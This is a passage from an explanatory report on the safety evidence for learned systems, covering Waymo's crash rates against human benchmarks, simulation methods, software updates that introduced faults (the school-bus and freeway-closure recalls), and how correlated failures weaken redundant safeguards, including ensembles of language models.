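| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals use the method Waymo names for its crash rates, which applies the Poisson distribution for counts of rare, independent events. They treat the human rate as exactly known, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's own count. A count of three serious crashes is consistent with a true average anywhere between 0.6 and 8.8, and even the upper end of that range is far below 58.

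Waymo had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The reduction was smallest for rear-end collisions, at 48% (88 injury crashes against 169 expected).

Results for single cities need more careful interpretation. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance. By the rule of three, a count of zero is compatible with a true average of up to three, so Waymo's rate there is probably at least 70% lower. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two, so they could easily have had none as well.

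### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver.

The researchers' main problem was that companies had to report any contact, such as a parking-lot gate touching the car, while people often do not report real crashes. They reduced 1,692 reports from all companies to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred while the automation was off. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars.

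That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95% interval, 60% to 75%).

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
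| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the Austin difference as 4%, because of rounding. Either figure rests on two crashes, compared with the 1.9 that human drivers would have had. Waymo's true crash rate could have been more than 80% lower than the human rate or more than three times as high. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and, by its own count, had 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

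The overall result depends heavily on which incidents the researchers judged serious enough to count. They left out 308 of the 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would be about 80% higher than the human rate, although this would compare every Waymo incident, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to police. The two rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly left out about 139 of the 308. That seems unlikely, because they included the doubtful cases, and police had been involved in only 16% of all the incidents they judged too minor.

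The study is independent in its method, but the crash descriptions and the mileage still came from Waymo.

### Deaths

Human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. That rate includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison does not cover. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving in Waymo's areas, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six human-driven vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. This comparison is better because it counts vehicles, as Waymo does, so a fatal crash between two cars counts twice.

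Driverless Waymo cars had no fatal crashes over the 50 million miles in the IIHS study. But human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over those miles, and would have a 33% chance of having none. Waymo does not publish deaths separately for the full distance. It reports three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless there was another among the crashes whose police reports it could not obtain.

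The conclusion depends on how many of the three were fatal. If human drivers average six, they would have none less than 1% of the time, at most one about 2%, at most two about 6%, and at most three about 15%. With none or one, Waymo's rate would be lower than the human rate by the usual statistical standard. With two or three, it would probably be lower, but chance could explain the difference. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

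The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Chance could plausibly explain a count of three only if Waymo's estimate of the human rate were more than six times too high. It would be surprising if a fleet with so few serious crashes had fatal ones as often as human drivers do. Speeding, drinking and distraction cause many road deaths, and automated driving removes the risk of a driver being drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

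But this evidence is indirect. A learned system could have a rare failure that kills people without first causing many lesser injuries, and the simulations were Waymo's own. The direct evidence should improve soon. At twice the distance, human drivers would be involved in about 12 fatal crashes, and five or fewer for Waymo would be convincing evidence that its rate is lower. If Waymo's true rate is 80% lower, it has about a 96% chance of being involved in five or fewer.

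### Disputes over the human benchmark

Almost all of these conclusions depend on the human benchmark, the rate of harm under human drivers. Waymo raises its benchmark for injury crashes because it assumes that 32% of them are not reported to the police. That figure is a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction to its benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

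Location makes a bigger difference. San Francisco was one of Waymo's weakest cities in the IIHS study, but in Waymo's own figures it has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city, 90%. Much of this discrepancy comes from the crash rates used for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is about 1.3. Part of that gap comes from the correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's cars at the time drove mostly in the dense city. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting may also have affected the IIHS result for San Francisco.

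Waymo's choice seems fairer, because driving downtown is harder than driving in a suburb. But even under the assumptions least favourable to the company, its injury crash rate is about 55% lower than that of human drivers. Comparing all of Waymo's injury crashes, however minor, with the uncorrected IIHS rate for human drivers in every area gives 0.67 per million miles against about 1.5.

Neither comparison covers freeways, because Waymo has driven few miles on them. The record therefore provides no direct evidence about the roads that California barred the company from in November 2026. Waymo's cities also have little snow, and its benchmark does not adjust for the time of day. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower roads are probably less harmful, although the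 neighbourhood weighting in Waymo's own analysis should correct for some of this. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts were also concerned that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

Empty cars also lower the number of injuries. A human-driven car always has someone in it, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across all companies' driverless cars. Among crashes above a minimum severity, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars, against 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

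That result concerns how often a crash injures someone, not how often cars crash. Empty cars cannot explain most of Waymo's advantage. If Waymo's 183 injury crashes rose in the same proportion as Jang's figures, there would be about 285, still 72% fewer than human drivers would have had. Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes was also as large as its reduction in injury crashes, and airbags open in a crash even when the car is empty.

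Outsiders still rely on Waymo for much of the data. The law requires Waymo to report its crashes, and NHTSA can investigate if reports look inconsistent, but the company publishes its mileage voluntarily. Other operators publish too little for anyone to calculate their crash rates in the same way. Companies also write the crash descriptions, and the wording can affect what researchers conclude. When Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions, the model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit something. Reports can also be incomplete. NHTSA took action against Cruise, a former Waymo competitor, for failing to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

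Insurance claims are a partial check, because people seeking compensation file them. The claims comparison over 25.3 million miles mentioned earlier also compared Waymo with human drivers of recent car models, which have better safety equipment than the average car. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers. This suggests that newer cars alone do not explain its record, although Waymo produced the comparison with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Washington (2026) reported in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, a US insurers' association, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims.

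People also disagree about which human drivers to compare the cars with. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA called the average a "way too low" bar, and Teoh and colleagues likewise say that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a system safe. Comparing the cars with sober, attentive drivers would be harder, because nobody records how many miles such people drive. The average is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but that does not settle whether beating it should be enough for approval.

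### New software and new cities

The rule of three applies only if the system stays the same throughout the test. Waymo's total combines miles from every software release that has driven without a human, including some that no longer exist. The company says that most of the miles are recent and that splitting up the total would leave too few for firm conclusions. Both points are reasonable, but an average over past versions does not show that the latest one is as good. Waymo has had to recall software to correct faults.

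The rarer an outcome is, the longer a new software version must drive to build its own safety record. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the company's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so 14 million miles without one would show that a version is no worse than they are. The fleet covers that distance in less than four weeks. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take about 136 million miles without one, or about eight months of driving. A company that replaces its software more often than that cannot collect enough evidence about deaths from any single version.

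Bayesian methods offer a way to count some of the old evidence. Suppose the old versions had $k_0$ serious crashes in $T_0$ million miles, and the new one has had $k$ in $T$ million. An analyst can count each old mile as a fraction $w$ of a new one. With every rate equally plausible at the start, the updated belief about the new version's rate is

$$p(\lambda \mid \text{data}) \propto \lambda^{\,w k_0 + k}\; e^{-\lambda (w T_0 + T)}$$

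Waymo's old record is 3 serious crashes ($k_0 = 3$) in 271 million miles ($T_0 = 271$). Suppose a new version has driven 10 million miles without a serious crash. If the old record counts fully ($w = 1$), there is a 95% probability that the new version's rate is below 0.03 serious crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.21. If the old record counts for a tenth ($w = 0.1$), the 95% limit rises to about 0.10. If it does not count at all ($w = 0$), the limit is 0.30, and the new version could be worse than human drivers.

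The new version has driven too little for crash counts to determine $w$, so engineers have to judge it from what they changed, which is difficult after retraining a network. The method makes the assumed value of $w$ explicit, but the answer still depends on it.

The same formula applies to a new city, though some evidence supports counting miles driven in earlier cities. When Waymo first included Atlanta in its analysis, after 5.4 million miles, it had 86% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said in the company's release that consistent results across locations strengthen the conclusions. That consistency is a good reason to expect similar results in another warm American city, but a much weaker reason to expect them in a city with snowy winters. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply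 to places where Waymo starts driving later.

A single failure rate can also hide a weakness within one city. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that it rarely suits learned components, whose performance depends strongly on conditions such as rain. Suppose a pedestrian detector succeeds in 3,000 trials, only 30 of them in heavy rain. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% for all trials together, but 10% for those in heavy rain. Herd and colleagues therefore divide the operational design domain into situations and keep a separate Bayesian estimate for each. They then combine the estimates according to how often each situation occurs:

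$$p_{\text{fail}} = \sum_s P(s)\, p_{\text{fail}}(s)$$

The method revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate had hidden when it was tested on an object detector trained on driving images. The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation and that somebody has chosen the right situations. Both assumptions become harder to satisfy as the list of situations grows. Three yes-or-no conditions make eight situations, but ten make 1,024, and most of those would have very little data.

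### Simulated miles

Simulation can produce many more miles, and developers can repeat the same test for each new version. Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, however, so researchers make dangerous events more common and correct for this afterwards. The standard method is importance sampling. If an event has probability $p(x)$ on real roads and $q(x)$ in the simulator, each simulated crash that follows from it counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a crash:

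$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{crash in trip } i]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in a million, and the system under test crashes in 2% of those cases. Its real rate of crashes from cut-ins is then 2 in 100 million trips. A simulator that produces a cut-in on one trip in 100 would generate about 1,000 cut-ins and 20 crashes in 100,000 trips. Each crash is weighted by the real cut-in rate divided by the simulated rate, $10^{-6}/10^{-2} = 10^{-4}$. The estimated crash rate is $20 \times 10^{-4}/100{,}000 = 2 \times 10^{-8}$ per trip, which matches the real rate. If the simulator produced cut-ins at their real rate, it would take about a billion trips to see 20 crashes.

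*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that uses a learned program to choose when road users should behave dangerously. According to the paper, this makes estimating crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At the upper end of that range, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would shrink to 2,750.

Sun and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated runs. They estimated that it would crash once every 240 miles, more than 2,000 times the rate they gave for human drivers. The runs also exposed a weakness in Autoware, which braked to a stop after a car cut in front of it and then pulled away so slowly that the car behind hit it.

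For the crash-rate estimate, the researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users and the state of the traffic lights. They therefore tested only how it planned its driving, and the estimate excludes errors in recognising pedestrians or cyclists. Simulating camera images and laser measurements would test perception too, but differences between simulated and real sensor data could then affect the result.

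The estimate also depends on the simulated traffic behaving like real traffic. If dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common on real roads as in the simulator, the estimated crash rate from cut-ins will be a tenth of the true rate, however many trips are simulated. Sun and colleagues calibrate their traffic with recordings of real driving and crash statistics, which should work reasonably well for common kinds of crash. Very rare events leave few real cases to calibrate with, and the estimate omits any event that the simulator never produces.

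Simulation is better at finding failures than at proving that they are rare. A crash in simulation can show engineers a fault that they can check on a test track. If there are no crashes in a billion simulated miles, the rule of three gives a very low upper bound on the crash rate, but only for driving in the simulator.

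## Software updates that create failures and repairs that do not hold

Companies often change learned systems to correct faults or to cover new places. Any software update can break something that worked before. Engineers can usually work out what a change to ordinary code could affect, but they mostly can't do this for a trained network.

### Entanglement

When the infusion pump's manufacturer adds a drug, its engineers can trace which code the change affects and rerun the old tests, called regression tests, to check that the rest still works. If the limit for morphine shares no code or data with the new drug, adding the drug cannot alter that limit.

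A network has no such boundaries, because most weights contribute to many outputs. A hypothetical program might decide whether a car should wait behind a stationary vehicle or drive around it. The program adds up the weights of the vehicle's features: −1 for being stationary, −0.5 for being large and +2 for flashing lights. The car waits if the total is positive.

| Vehicle ahead | Right action | Score before update | Score after update |
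|---|---|---|---|
| School bus (stationary, large, flashing) | Wait | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Parked truck (stationary, large) | Drive around | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Broken-down small car (stationary, flashing) | Drive around | 1.0 | −0.2 |

Before the update, the car gets stuck behind broken-down cars. The developers train the program on that example, and training lowers the weight of every feature present by the same amount, here 0.6. The car now drives around the broken-down car, as it should, but it also drives around the school bus, even though the program never had a rule about school buses that the developers could have changed.

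Weights of −3, 2 and 2 would handle all three vehicles correctly, and training could produce them if the developers kept the school bus among the examples. Retraining therefore tends to preserve old behaviour on cases that are in the training data, but developers can confirm this only for the cases they test.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google called this problem entanglement and summed it up as "changing anything changes everything". They applied the phrase to a model's inputs, its training settings and the choice of training data.

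The rest of a system can also come to depend on a model's errors. Suppose a pedestrian detector gives distant pedestrians a confidence of 0.7 and shadows 0.4, so engineers program the car to brake above 0.6. A new detector gives the pedestrians 0.5 and the shadows 0.1. It separates the two better, but with the old threshold the car no longer brakes for distant pedestrians. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would fix this, but someone has to remember that the threshold depends on the detector. Sculley and colleagues warned that other teams may use a model's output without its developers knowing, and that when one model is used to correct another, the system can reach a point where improving either model makes the whole system worse.

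### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. On $m$ test cases, the negative flip rate is

$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[f_{\text{old}}(x_j) = y_j \ \text{and}\ f_{\text{new}}(x_j) \neq y_j\big]$$

If PFR is the rate of positive flips, the cases that the new model gets right and the old one got wrong, then the two models' error rates are related by

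$$\hat{e}_{\text{new}} = \hat{e}_{\text{old}} + \mathrm{NFR} - \mathrm{PFR}$$

A lower error rate shows only that an update corrected more errors (positive flips) than it introduced (negative flips). Suppose an old model errs on 500 of 10,000 cases and a new one errs on 400. The new model may have corrected 100 errors and introduced none, or it may have corrected 300 and introduced 200, so that half its errors are new. In the second case, a radiologist who had learned which of the old model's scans to double-check would now be checking some of the wrong ones.

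Sijie Yan and colleagues studied such flips in image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), and found them even when the new model was more accurate overall. They reduced the flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, especially on examples the old one had got right. Combining several networks also helped but required more computation. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues described the same problem in language model updates and reduced it with a small additional trained component.

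The 51% disagreement between D'Amour and colleagues' near-identical networks suggests that retraining alone can change many answers. Only some of those disagreements would be negative flips, in which the old network was right and the new one is wrong.

Developers can look for negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, by rerunning old cases. If a new model repeats 3,000 earlier successes without an error, its true negative flip rate on similar cases could still be as high as 0.1%, according to the rule of three at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that makes a million such decisions a day would make 1,000 new errors daily.

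### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the notice a manufacturer must file when it recalls vehicles.

Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The older features then made the car drive on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Those features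 were not known to have caused this problem before the release.

Waymo installed the release on most of its fleet in mid-September. The first known case was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm retracted. Waymo's monitoring recorded the event, but police issued no citation. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On October 30, a company committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. All affected cars received the correction between November 5 and 17. In December, Waymo formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault, from September 25 to November 14, and reported no collisions.

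NHTSA had begun its own investigation on October 17 because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta, also on September 22. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and along the other side of the bus past the stop arm. The agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before. This is consistent with Waymo's account, since cars could have passed school buses for other reasons before the August release.

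A rough calculation suggests why testing might miss such a fault. The fleet drove about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, or about 18 million miles in the nine weeks between mid-September and the end of the repair. Twelve citations over that distance is one per 1.5 million miles. Waymo would have had to drive the new release about 4.5 million miles before launch to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such event. Many events lead to no citation, so the true rate was higher and somewhat less driving would have been enough.

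Staging school-bus stops on a test track would be far quicker. But the software might have passed a test with only a bus, because the fault appeared only when the software also classified the car as blocking someone. To include that condition deliberately, a tester would have had to suspect that a change in prediction could affect a feature for letting buses through.

Waymo does not state in its recall reports which parts of the software are learned. Developers of driving systems commonly use learned components to predict other road users' movements, so the August change may have been a retrained or redesigned network. It could also have been ordinary code, since conventional programs fail in the same way when a new function passes unexpected values to an old one. The case is therefore good evidence that a change in one part of a system can make a harmless feature elsewhere dangerous, but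 weaker evidence about entanglement inside a network.

### After the school-bus repair

When Waymo announced the recall in December 2025, it said it believed its software fixes were sufficient. Texas authorities had asked it to suspend service in school districts, but it declined (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

About five weeks later, on the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. According to the preliminary, video-based account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, an employee or contractor who advises cars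 from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went past. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including one that followed the Waymo car, and none crashed.

The November correction concerned cars that moved off to avoid blocking others. In January the car moved off after a person gave it a wrong answer. The danger to a child crossing the road is the same in both cases, but the correction could have worked as intended without preventing the January violation. On December 3, 2025, almost six weeks before the January event, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The agency also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would make it possible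 to calculate a failure rate per encounter.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall solved the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 school bus violations and Atlanta's public schools six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then continued while a student crossed the street. The public version of NHTSA's filing leaves out the total number of incidents, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) pointed out.

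These incidents show that the repair did not end the violations. They don't show whether it made them rarer, because the period after the repair is much longer than the period before it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months. If incidents had continued at a constant rate for the next 12 months, 12 in every 14, or 86%, would have come after the repair. If 60% came after it instead, the monthly rate would have fallen by 75%, from 20 to 5 per 100 total incidents, though most incidents would still have come after the repair. If the incidents stopped four months after the repair, a constant rate until then would put two thirds of them after it.

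Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). If accurate, this is substantial evidence of improvement. Waymo received 12 citations in about seven weeks in autumn 2025. At that pace, it would have received more than 30 during the roughly five months that schools were open between the end of March and early November, so chance is not a plausible explanation for receiving none.

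Citations are an incomplete measure, though, because a police officer or camera must record the violation. The first known event in September 2025 produced no citation. The November repair alone also cannot explain the improvement, since violations continued into January. Later software releases or changes in remote assistance may account for much of the improvement. In its query, NHTSA will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

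### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo went through a similar sequence on freeways, with more repairs. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or did both.

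The June repair addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also changed how it handled planned closures, and it began returning cars to freeways on June 25. But *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that at least eight more cars entered closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated the software on November 6 so that cars would encounter closed lanes less often, but a few days later three more drove into lanes closed off with cones.

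| Period in 2026 | Cars entering closed lanes | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| April | 6 | Freeway restrictions, then better information about closures |
| May 18 | 7 | Freeway restrictions, then new software in June |
| October 1 to November 6 | At least 8 | Software update on November 6 |
| A few days later | 3 | Second recall |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed its freeway ban on November 11. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that the department cited three cars that had entered a construction closure near Burlingame on November 5 and one that tried to get past police vehicles the next day. The police were holding back traffic at the time. The department stressed that the new incidents came after corrective actions for the ones in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. It will lift the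 ban only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems. That includes proving that its cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo filed the second closed-lane recall on November 19. It was still working on the repair and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). On the same day, it recalled the software for another fault, which had led to a collision after a car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection and something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had already repaired that fault. The two recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls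 On The Same Day*, 2026).

The June repair may have had some effect despite the later freeway entries. That recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, and the autumn incidents also involved the sixth. Nobody outside the company can calculate whether the failure rate fell without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly. But construction crews can close a lane in many ways, such as with signs at a ramp, a line of cones or a parked truck. As with the pedestrian detector, nobody can list every way a closed lane might look on camera, so a repair based on the closures that caused the last incidents may not cover the next one.

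### Making updates safer

Releasing an update gradually exposes common faults while few cars have them, but rare faults take a long time to appear. If a tenth of Waymo's 2025 fleet had received the August release first, those cars would have driven about 200,000 miles a week. At one citation per 1.5 million miles, the first citation would have taken seven or eight weeks on average. A company can find rare faults sooner by monitoring for the behaviour itself, as Waymo did, and by replaying every recorded encounter with a school bus through each new version before release.

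Engineers can also add a fixed rule that takes priority over the parts that change. Waymo's school-bus repair did something like this, since staying stopped for the bus now takes priority over clearing the way for others. Reviewers can check such a rule without knowing how the predictions work, and it should still apply after later changes to them. However, the rule depends on the car recognising the bus and its signals, which is what the remote assistant in Austin was asked about.

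Avoiding updates would be worse in many cases, because known faults would remain while the roads kept changing. Waymo achieved its low overall crash rate over many releases, so its updates have evidently not made the cars dangerous in general. A correction can also reach every car quickly, and the one for school buses took 12 days. Five other vehicles also passed the bus in Austin, and their drivers cannot be corrected this way. For medical devices, regulators can approve a plan for certain changes in advance, so that a manufacturer does not have to choose between leaving a known fault in place and going through a long new review.

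## Why backups, monitors and human supervisors miss failures

Neither testing nor repair removes every failure from a learned component, so engineers add safeguards. A second program can check the component, a monitor can raise an alarm, or a person can step in. A safeguard helps less if it fails on the same occasions as the component it protects.

### How correlation undoes redundancy

Suppose a hospital has two safeguards against wrong doses, and each misses one wrong dose in 1,000. If they fail independently, only one wrong dose in a million gets past both. Redundancy can therefore make a very reliable system out of less reliable parts.

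The gain shrinks quickly if the failures are correlated. Let $p$ be the probability that each safeguard fails and $\rho$ the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

| Correlation | Both safeguards fail | Improvement over one safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Once in 1,000,000 cases | 1,000 times |
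| 0.01 | Once in 91,000 | 91 times |
| 0.1 | Once in 9,900 | 10 times |
| 0.4 | Once in 2,500 | 2.5 times |

When two safeguards rarely fail, the correlation $\rho$ between their failures is roughly the chance that one fails when the other already has. If each fails once in 1,000 times, a correlation of 0.1 makes joint failures about 100 times as common as they would be if the failures were independent.

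This can happen even if the safeguards don't influence each other. Suppose 1% of wrong doses are hard to spot, and each safeguard misses 10% of those and none of the rest. Each still misses one in 1,000 wrong doses overall. Even if they fail independently on the hard cases, both miss one in 10,000 of all wrong doses (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1). The correlation between their failures is about 0.1, and it arises only because the same cases are hard for both.

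A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly independent safeguards fail for the same reason. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

### Programs written separately

Copies of a program share its systematic faults, so engineers proposed N-version programming. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

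Of the 27 versions of the program, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests. Based on their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the versions had failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but computer rounding can make their answers differ in borderline cases. The students had made the same mistakes without talking to each other, and the researchers thought the specification was not to blame.

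Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Their original conclusion was that N-version programming may still help, but that engineers can't calculate its reliability by assuming that the versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million-test run, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the failures came from the same mistake in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size.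 Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

Majority voting still cut failures by about two thirds. On average, a single program failed on 387 tests and a group of three failed on 131. But if the programs had failed independently, an average group of three would have failed on only about 0.3 tests in a million, so correlated failures made voting far less effective than it could have been in theory.

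### Different AI models with the same errors

A hospital could ask several companies' models the same question and act only if they agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

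Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this agreement, because they make every accurate model "wrong" in the same way. They can't easily explain why one Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

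Newer models also fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% interval, 3.0% to 8.1%). Neither a vote among the models nor a program that picks one model's answer can be right on those problems. The correlations between pairs of models would predict only about 2%, so relying on them would underestimate how often all the models fail. The count is small, and a few of the 17 may be grading errors.

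A majority vote among models can also fail when some of them are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about Colombian law, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The best single model was right on 90.5%, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, because the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer and outvoted the others.

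Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss as a number of independent votes. If $k$ models have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, their combined vote carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding models at the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.39, or 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences too, so the figures may not carry over to tasks with clearer answers.

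*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which fixed groups of three models answered 200 radiology questions. The groups were less accurate than their best member. On 5.9% of the questions, all three models chose the same wrong option.

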